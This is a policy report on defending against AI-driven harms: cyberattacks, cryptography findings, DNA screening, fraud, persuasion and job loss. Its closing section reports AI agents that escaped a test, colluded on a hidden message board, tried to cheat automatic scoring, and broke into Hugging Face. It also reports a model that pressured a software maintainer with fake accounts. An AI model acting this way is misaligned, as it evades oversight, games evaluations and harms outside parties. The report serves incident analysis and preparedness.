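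James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA about the June export controls, considers the danger overstated. He thinks the underlying problem is that companies have been free to sell insecure software for decades, and he expects automated searches for flaws to improve security immensely. Horne largely agrees about the cause. Lewis is less convincing when he writes that there are no real-world examples of the risk, since the 2025 campaign is one, even if few of its intrusions succeeded. The improvement he expects also depends on users installing the resulting patches.

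### Defences that work against any model

The NCSC expects that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on it. An attacker using an AI model has to discover what the defender already knows about the network. The agency adds that defenders will lose this advantage if they don't invest in using it.

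A water company that installs security updates promptly removes the easiest ways for an AI agent to break in. If the agent gets in anyway, it will look for passwords, so accounts should require a second proof of identity, and nobody's everyday account should be able to control the pumps.

Dividing the network into segments forces the agent to get past a barrier to move between them. If an attack would otherwise succeed six times in ten, and the agent gets past an added barrier one time in three, the attack will succeed only two times in ten. The barrier is also a good place for an alarm, since an office computer has no ordinary reason to contact a pump. If an attack still succeeds, offline backups and a rehearsed manual procedure let the company keep supplying water while it rebuilds its systems. These defences don't depend on which model the agent runs on, so they also work against agents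 using stolen American models or free Chinese ones.

The UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury gave financial firms much the same advice on 15 May 2026. They warned that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. They told firms to find, rank and repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, automating where appropriate, and to prepare for flaws that others would find in software the firms buy or download. The authorities said boards should understand the danger well enough to pay for this work, including replacing systems that no longer receive patches. They also advised firms to consider whether they have the right insurance.

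The statement applied existing rules on operational resilience and created no new ones. The Five Eyes agencies went a little further in June, when they told executives that they must not only have controls but also be confident the controls will work in a real incident (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). A bank can best get that confidence by staging an attack on itself and restoring a service from its backups.

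Defenders can also use AI. The British government planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot in which frontier models would search its networks for weaknesses. It then extended the project to live systems, where the models found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. The NCSC is spending £70 million on a centre to do similar work for critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks inside organisations.

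Defenders don't always need a closed model. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence, according to The Decoder.

Automated repair has its own risks. Attackers have begun planting malicious code in the public libraries that programmers and AI agents take components from, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that agents can spread it further without anyone noticing. An agent that installs every update as soon as it is released could let an attacker in. It's safer to try each update on a copy of the system first and keep a way to undo it. Skipping some of these steps may be justified for the most urgent patches, and organisations should decide in advance who can make that choice.

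### Why small organisations fall behind

A small clinic may use much of the same software as a large hospital but have only one part-time technician to look after it. Some of its equipment probably no longer receives patches because the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", in which organisations put off upgrades to save money. In June he predicted that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028, as Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports.

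Small organisations used to have some protection because they weren't worth a skilled attacker's time. That protection is disappearing now that a model can do the work for tens of dollars. The small, unmonitored network that Kimi K3 broke into is more like a clinic's than a bank's. A clinic is also likely to need longer for repairs than the adaptation buffer allows.

Telling a clinic to patch faster won't help much if it has nobody to do the work. Software makers could do more of that work, and the British government plans to consult on making them liable for breaches that insecure products cause. A national agency could also search many small organisations' systems for weaknesses, with their permission. If each search cost $46, the price of GLM-5.2's simulated attacks, the computing for 1,000 organisations would cost $46,000. The agency would have to spend far more on people to check the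 findings and help with repairs, but even a fairly poor country could afford to start with its hospitals and water suppliers.

### Who received early access?

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to its Mythos model, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase and Apple. Foreign banks and governments soon wanted to join. PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* describes their worry that they would learn less about the model than their American counterparts. But Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said that although everyone was trying to get access, it was right to limit it for now (techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*).

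The table shows the main recipients outside the original group.

| Date in 2026 | Recipient | Model |
|---|---|---|
| April | Britain's AISI, for testing | Mythos Preview |
| End of May | Japan's three largest banks | Mythos Preview |
| Early June | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| By 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 |

British banks were promised access to Anthropic's Mythos model before Japanese banks were. In mid-April an Anthropic executive said that British banks would receive it within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Six weeks later they were still waiting, according to an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. In the meantime OpenAI wrote to the European Commission, and Payment Expert (2026) contrasts OpenAI's willingness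 to let Europeans try its models with Anthropic's caution.

Japan sought access to Mythos through the US government. On 12 May, officials from the three banks met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo, and the US side signalled that it would view their request favourably (Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*). Ten days later, according to Aesop Academy (2026), Japan's finance minister announced that the banks would have the model within two weeks. She also set up a 36-member working group, including the banks, the Bank of Japan and the Japanese branches of Anthropic and OpenAI. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reports that the banks got access at the end of May. The working group may be more useful than the access itself, because banks that share what they learn can protect others that never get the model.

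The June expansion was much larger. The Free Press Journal lists organisations in Canada, Australia, France, Germany, India and South Korea among the recipients, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* adds Italy, Switzerland, New Zealand and others, all friendly to the United States. No African or Latin American country appears on either list. Anthropic required each new member to meet its security standards, which makes sense for such a powerful hacking tool but favours organisations that are already well defended.

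Much more is publicly known about who received the model than about what they did with it. The first 50 partners used it to search their own code and found the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic reported. The Japanese banks wanted it to strengthen their defences, but there is little public evidence of what they or the other foreign members found or how much they have fixed. As far as outsiders can tell, other countries therefore still benefit from the programme mostly through patches to widely used software.

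### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Computers usually set up a private connection over the internet by agreeing on a secret key, even though others may intercept their messages. The older methods for this, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from a large enough product. A powerful quantum computer could recover them, so the US standards agency NIST has published post-quantum standards that depend on different mathematics.

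AI is now helping to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Both say there is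 no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Other governments depended on what Washington chose to tell them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He expected the threat to remain a national security matter and did not think criminals would be able to exploit it.

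Some companies were also briefed. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm was one of them and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The Financial Times later reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. People who weren't briefed can't tell how cautious Prince was being.

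Keeping the methods secret gives defenders time, because publishing them would help attackers before most systems had changed. But secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are, and a ministry that doesn't know which algorithms they affect can't easily decide what to replace first. The methods may not stay secret for long, because two companies found weaknesses independently within months and a third developer could do the same. Both companies also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research.

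Post-quantum encryption, unlike Mythos, is available to everyone. NIST's standards are public, so a government in Nairobi or Jakarta can adopt them without American permission or a frontier model. On 2 December, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) to help organisations and governments switch. Many people will get the new encryption through ordinary updates. Whitehouse said that it already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

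The rest will take longer. The NCSC still wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that this deadline is not optional. Migration also can't protect messages someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If a hospital uses the old encryption in 2029 to send records that must stay private for 20 years, those records are safe only if nobody can break that encryption before 2049. Organisations should therefore start with whatever has to stay secret longest.

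They should also make sure they can replace the new methods later. Two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of cryptography that the new standards use. The attack is unrelated to the December findings and poses no known threat to current systems, but it shows that the new methods may need replacing too. The NSA advises organisations to make their algorithms easy to change, as does the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026). This is hardest for old devices whose cryptography is fixed in hardware. An organisation that can't afford to replace these devices can route their traffic through a newer machine that encrypts it again with a post-quantum method.

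## What limits the harm from biological misuse, deception and job loss?

Much of the harm that AI can do outside computer networks depends on the actions of an ordinary organisation, such as a company shipping DNA, a bank sending a payment or an employer deciding not to hire. A society can intervene at these points whichever model is involved, even if it has no influence over the model's developer. Researchers have tested some of these interventions much more thoroughly than others.

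### Screening DNA orders

A chatbot can help someone plan a biological attack, but the attacker still needs physical material. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Users of open-weight models can remove such safeguards, but a company that makes synthetic DNA can still refuse an attacker's order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis, the step that turns a digital sequence into genetic material, as the key point for intercepting misuse.

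To screen an order, the supplier compares each sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and, if the order matches the list, whether they have a legitimate reason for it. Large suppliers have done this voluntarily since the late 2000s, but smaller ones have done it inconsistently.

Britain, the EU and the United States are at different stages of turning this practice into law.

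| | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November, in full force from October 2027 | Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences, and the suppliers they buy from | Loss of funding, and up to five years without access to more |
| EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue |
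| Britain | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Nobody | None |

The American policy is the most detailed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised.

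The policy's main gap is that it covers only federally funded work. Private laboratories and companies can still buy from suppliers that don't screen orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to require screening for everyone (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Two bipartisan bills would do so, but Congress has passed neither. Until it does, a future president can weaken the policy without a vote.

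Biosecurity experts have found other weaknesses, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines do not apply to those already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back these older machines but don't have to. The government has also given NIST a lot of work for the next 340 days without promising the money for it.

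The EU's proposal would go further because it covers every supplier, whoever the customer is. It is part of a much larger Biotech Act that would also change clinical trial rules, which member states were still discussing in July (Council of the EU, 2026). France already includes synthetic DNA in its lists of controlled pathogens but has not told suppliers how to screen for it, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

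Britain asks suppliers of synthetic DNA to verify every customer's identity and to update the information every 18 months. In August ministers were considering a law, according to the Bloomberg report *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Star, 2026). A British law would have limited effect unless the other main centres of DNA synthesis had similar laws, because customers can order from abroad.

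Most other countries have no screening rules. Mehta and Hopkins list China and India among them. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined an international industry group and say they follow the group's screening standards.

American rules can partly make up for this. Buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases, so foreign suppliers have a reason to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. But they made that estimate before the November policy appeared, and a rule limited to federally funded buyers will reach fewer suppliers.

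### Does the screening work?

Screening software is fairly good at recognising dangerous sequences, including some that AI has altered. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening tools missed them. After the makers updated their tools, the tools caught on average 97 per cent of the redesigned versions most likely to still work.

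*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) examined four of the updated tools in a follow-up test with shorter fragments, which are harder to recognise. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after another upgrade. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still sees an urgent need for other methods because comparing sequences may not keep working as AI design improves.

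Good screening software helps only if suppliers use it and act on its warnings. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent 38 suppliers test orders that should have raised questions, and 36 filled them. Regulators also lack an agreed way to check a supplier's screening, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, which describes current practice as highly uneven. NIST's planned tests of suppliers would address this weakness.

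The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to pass realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if suppliers meet these targets, up to one in ten could fail a test. The funder therefore also wants regulators to avoid disclosing which suppliers are weak, so that criminals can't easily find them.

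A poorer country can join this effort without building its own tools. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science provides free screening software, according to *Closing the implementation gap*. A government in Kenya or Indonesia could require universities to buy only from suppliers that screen, as the US government does through its research grants.

### Limiting an outbreak

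Screening DNA orders can't prevent a natural epidemic, and Gronvall notes that researchers can alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence. She therefore also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These defences work much the same way whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

A health service has to notice an outbreak before it can respond. Sewage testing can help because infected people shed some pathogens before they see a doctor, or without ever falling ill. British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage in 2022 and offered booster vaccines to young children. London had no known case of paralysis, though nobody can tell how many cases the boosters prevented.

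Most sewage programmes test only for known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an engineered pathogen, but it costs more and may miss one that is still rare. Countries also have a reason not to report what they find. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many governments responded by banning travel from the region.

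Protective equipment reduces infections while doctors work out what the disease is. In a trial in Bangladesh with about 340,000 adults, free masks and a promotion campaign raised mask use from 13 to 42 per cent and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 per cent, even though the masks were mostly simple ones and most people still didn't wear them. A well-fitted respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of the particles in a standard test, and reusable models last for years, so a hospital can store enough for all its staff. Supply is the weak point, as countries that relied on imported masks found in 2020 when exporters kept them for their own people.

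Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. If the people in a room release virus at a steady rate, the amount in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to the supply of clean air, so raising that supply from two to six room volumes an hour cuts the amount by about two thirds. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in the Marche region of Italy found that the risk of COVID-19 infection was at least 74 per cent lower in the 316 with mechanical ventilation, though some of that gap may be due to other differences between the schools. In 2023, an American engineering body published a standard for controlling infections through indoor air, but it is voluntary, and few countries require anything similar.

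Vaccines are the last defence to arrive in an outbreak. The first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and the G7 countries have since adopted a target of 100 days. A 2024 modelling study estimated that meeting this target in the COVID-19 pandemic would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. The estimate depends on factories and clinics making and delivering doses that quickly. Many regions have no vaccine factories. In August 2025, the US government also cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that companies can redesign fastest. A programme based in South Africa is teaching manufacturers in other developing countries to make mRNA vaccines, which would make those countries less dependent on imports.

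### Stopping a fraudulent payment

In January 2024, criminals used deepfakes of senior colleagues on a video call to trick an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup into making 15 transfers totalling about $25 million. Looking more carefully at the call would probably not have helped. A meta-analysis of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants found that people correctly distinguished real from AI-generated media about 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

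Verifying a payment is more reliable than trying to spot a fake face, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is. Arup's employee could have called the finance director back on a number already on file, or the firm could have required a second person to approve large transfers to new accounts.

Banks can also help protect their customers from scams. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to tell customers, before they pay, whether the name they entered matches the account. British banks can delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours. Singapore's police can order a bank to restrict the account of someone who insists on paying a scammer, which helps when the victim believes the scammer and ignores warnings.

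Britain also requires banks to refund most victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that criminals use. The industry body UK Finance reported that cases fell by a fifth in 2024 and losses fell by 2 per cent, to about £451 million. The refund rule took effect only that October, so it can't explain most of the fall. Cases fell even as voice cloning became easier, which is encouraging, but nobody knows how many involved AI. Bengio and colleagues report that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-generated scams are.

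These checks cover bank transfers much better than cryptocurrency or gift cards, and they recover little money once it leaves the country. Mobile money users in East Africa often have weaker protection than customers of European banks. East African regulators could require name checks and delays for unusual payments without knowing anything about the models that scammers use.

### How persuasive is AI?

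The effect of a political message depends on what people believe, since there is no payment for a bank to stop. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive versions made many factual claims and got more of them wrong than less persuasive versions did.

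The researchers also trained a small open-weight model until it was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger closed model. Limiting access to frontier models would therefore do little to prevent AI persuasion.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbot conversations about real elections and published the results in *Nature* the same month. In an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The team estimates that this is roughly four times the effect of traditional political advertising. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points.

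These are large effects for politics, but the participants had agreed to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot. A campaign would have to get voters to do the same, and rival campaigns would have chatbots too. The experiments also measured what people told researchers soon afterwards, not how they voted.

A conversation with a chatbot can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study of 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot using factual arguments reduced that belief by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A health ministry could use this method against a vaccine rumour, as long as people trusted the ministry enough to start the conversation.

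### Labels, provenance and training

Labelling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Telling people that AI had written the message made no significant difference to this effect, although almost all of them believed the label.

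Labelling news as "AI-generated" can do harm. In two experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label made people trust a headline less, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling the headline false. Labelling how a text was made is therefore a poor substitute for labelling whether it is accurate.

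Labels may be more useful for pictures and recordings, which people treat as evidence that something happened. One way to label them is content provenance, in which a camera or an AI program attaches a digitally signed record of the file's origin and edits. Viewers can check that nobody has altered the record. But a screenshot of the file doesn't include the record, and people who run an open-weight image generator can choose not to add one.

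Online platforms also often fail to show the record. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a description they had to open. China has required visible and embedded labels since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic content. Neither rule will stop someone who deliberately leaves the mark out. Provenance records are therefore better for proving that a recording is real, which matters to a court or an election commission, than for catching fakes.

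The evidence that media-literacy training works is stronger for some groups than for others. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave people a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell false headlines from mainstream ones by 26.5 per cent among about 4,900 Americans and by 17.5 per cent in an online sample of about 3,300 well-educated Indians. They had no measurable effect among about 3,700 people in a largely rural part of northern India. The benefit in the American group had faded several weeks later.

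Large campaigns are possible because the training can be very short. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users 90-second videos about common manipulation tricks, such as false choices and emotional language. In this experiment with 22,632 people, those who saw a video correctly recognised the tricks about five percentage points more often than those who had not. People who recognise a trick may still be persuaded by it, and neither study tested a chatbot that could answer a reader's doubts.

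### Protecting an election

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. Slovak law restricts campaigning and media coverage just before a vote, which made the recording harder to answer. No training programme works in two days, so election authorities have to decide beforehand who will check such a recording and how to announce what they find.

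Canada has given this job to five senior civil servants, who can alert the public during a campaign if interference threatens a free and fair election. This keeps the governing party from judging claims about its opponents. The panel set a high threshold and made no announcement in the 2019 or 2021 election. Voters must rely on the parties and the press if such an office never speaks, though frequent announcements may spread the rumours they correct.

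Authorities can also make election results easy to check. In Taiwan, officials hold up each paper ballot and read it out in front of observers. A fake video of ballot stuffing can still cause anger there, but many witnesses from all parties can contradict it. Paper ballots and public counts protect against lies about the count, though not about candidates. Any country can introduce them on its own, and countries have far more experience with them than with AI labels.

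### What do the 2026 job figures show?

AI can reduce employment without anyone misusing it. The latest large study, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, and very little from layoffs.

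The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but their figures do not show that it is the main one. The fall began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have replaced many people with it. Interest rates had also just risen sharply, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued.

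Two earlier studies come closer to separating AI from these other causes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to compare occupations within the same companies, which largely rules out causes that affect a whole company, such as high interest rates. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. Something else, such as a fall in demand for junior programmers, may still have affected those occupations at the same time.

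Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They found no effect of chatbots on either, and ruled out average changes larger than about 1 per cent. The study covers 11 occupations in the first two years after ChatGPT, before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves. It may also miss young people who never got a job in those occupations. The evidence is therefore consistent with fewer openings for beginners and little change for most people already in work.

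A country can lose jobs to AI even if few of its own companies use it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But nearly two million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced services, mostly for foreign clients. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the Philippines loses the jobs and has no say in the decision.

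### Insurance and retraining

Income insurance pays out when a person's pay stops, so nobody has to prove that AI was responsible. Denmark pays members of its unemployment funds up to 90 per cent of their former pay, with a cap, for up to two years. This lets people look for a suitable job without first selling their home. The International Labour Organization estimates that only about 17 per cent of unemployed people worldwide receive any cash benefit. In countries where most people work informally, a government would have to build a payment system before it could insure them.

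Ordinary unemployment insurance is a poor fit for the young people in the American figures, because it pays people who have lost a job and have a record of contributions, and these young people did not get the job in the first place. Denmark is a partial exception, since new graduates can join an insurance fund and draw a lower benefit. Elsewhere, subsidising employers who hire beginners may reach more of the people affected, though some employers would collect the subsidy for hiring they had already planned.

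Wage insurance helps older workers who find new jobs at lower pay. An American programme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner, and that the programme may have paid for itself through extra taxes and lower benefits. The programme was small, and it helped workers whose industries were shrinking while other employers were still hiring.

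Retraining has a mixed record. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of job programmes and found that training had little effect in the first year but more after two or three. Programmes have done better when they select applicants, train them for a particular local industry and work closely with employers who have vacancies. In the randomised trials of such programmes that Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed, participants earned 14 to 39 per cent more in the year after training. If AI removes beginners' jobs across many office occupations at once, it will be harder to know what to train people for, and by the time a two-year course ends, AI may be able to do the new job too.

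### Taxes when the profits are abroad

A country has to pay for these programmes just as its tax revenue falls, and a foreign AI company may pay little or no tax there. Suppose an employee costs a company €40,000 a year, of which the state receives €16,000 in taxes and contributions. The company replaces the employee with a foreign AI service, keeps the savings as profit and pays 25 per cent tax on them, while the employee finds no other work. Even if the AI service were free, the tax on the savings would be €10,000, which is €6,000 less than the state received before.

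| | AI service costs €5,000 | AI service costs €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's extra profit | €35,000 | €10,000 |
| Tax on that profit | €8,750 | €2,500 |
| Tax lost on the job | €16,000 | €16,000 |
| Net loss to the state | €7,250 | €13,500 |

The state loses money in both cases, even before it pays any unemployment benefit. It loses more when the provider charges a high price, because a larger share of the savings leaves the country. Value added tax doesn't help much, since businesses can usually reclaim it on what they buy.

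A government can tax foreign companies on their local sales instead of their profits. Britain and France do this for some digital services, such as search engines and online marketplaces, but would have to extend their taxes to cover AI subscriptions. The United States strongly opposes such taxes. In June 2025, Canada dropped its version two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

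A dependent country is safer taxing what stays within its borders. It could raise taxes on the profits of local companies that save money with AI, or on land and consumption, and cut taxes on wages so that employing people costs less. Local companies might invest less, but the US government would have less reason to object.

### Seeing job losses early

If companies mostly stop hiring, unemployment claims are a late and incomplete warning, and payroll records are better. British employers report to the tax authority every time they pay their staff, so statisticians can see each month how many people under 25 are on a payroll, by industry and region. But these reports don't include the person's occupation, so a fall in the number of junior lawyers might not show in the figures for law firms. A government could cheaply add a standard job code to the reports before it knows whether AI is destroying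 jobs.

Asking employers directly whether automation contributed to layoffs is less useful. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its mass-layoff form for companies to report this, and in the first months no company ticked it. Companies may not know whether automation played a part, and they have little to gain from admitting it. To get closer to the cause, a statistics office could ask a sample of companies each quarter which tasks they give to AI, then compare hiring at otherwise similar companies.

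### How much can a region do alone?

| | How fast the harm arrives | What a region can do by itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Weeks to months after an outbreak begins | Test sewage, clean indoor air, store respirators | Screening by foreign DNA suppliers, and vaccines if it can't make them |
| Deception | Minutes for a payment, hours or days for a false story | Check payments, refund victims, count votes in public | Labels on foreign platforms, and help recovering money from abroad |
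| Job loss | Months to years | Insure incomes, train people, improve payroll data | Agreement on taxing foreign providers |

Financial fraud is the harm a region can do most to limit on its own. Payment checks are fairly cheap, they also work against human scammers, and a regulator can require them within a year or two. A government that does not yet require them should do so before turning to labels and media-literacy campaigns, whose effects are smaller or less certain.

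Of the three harms, job loss leaves the most time to react. A government can expand unemployment insurance as the job figures get worse, if it already collects those figures and has a way to pay people. It does not need to establish first whether AI caused the losses, because people who can't find work need the money either way.

Biological defence is the hardest of the three to postpone. An outbreak can spread around the world faster than anyone can ventilate schools or build a vaccine factory. A region can't make foreign suppliers screen their orders, so it should press for screening but spend most of its own money on ventilation, respirators and testing, which will also help in the next natural epidemic.

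## What should governments prepare for an AI emergency that starts abroad?

An AI emergency can begin inside a foreign company and reach a country before anyone there knows that AI is involved. That country's government can't order the developer to stop its model or hand over its records, but it can prepare to learn of the danger early and to keep essential services running. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the most detailed picture so far of how such an emergency might unfold.

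### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own test problem. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had problems with no solution, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it.

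The investigators, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the timeline below relies on OpenAI's own technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who was aware |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet against the rules | An OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
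| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal server, and they let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–7 July | The server has failed; staff find that agents had taken control of it, close the gaps and restart testing | OpenAI's responders; the maker of the server software learns of the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face soon detects an intruder but can't identify it |
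| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, having also told law enforcement | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is safe | Neither company sees the connection |
| 20 July | Following a new alert the day before, OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

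The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets, so the damage was modest.

OpenAI told the victim, Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended, although OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May. The two companies made the connection only when they compared details on 20 July. Hugging Face already knew that two of the credentials OpenAI had found among its agents' files were stolen, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A warning with such details is much more useful than a general announcement that something has gone wrong.

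OpenAI could also stop the cause of the danger directly. It stopped the tests on 20 July and shut down the research model on 25 July. A foreign government would have had to ask OpenAI to take these steps.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

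In July, during a test by Britain's AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm. The incident shows that a country can cause an emergency abroad while testing someone else's model, so its testing body also needs a plan for warning others.

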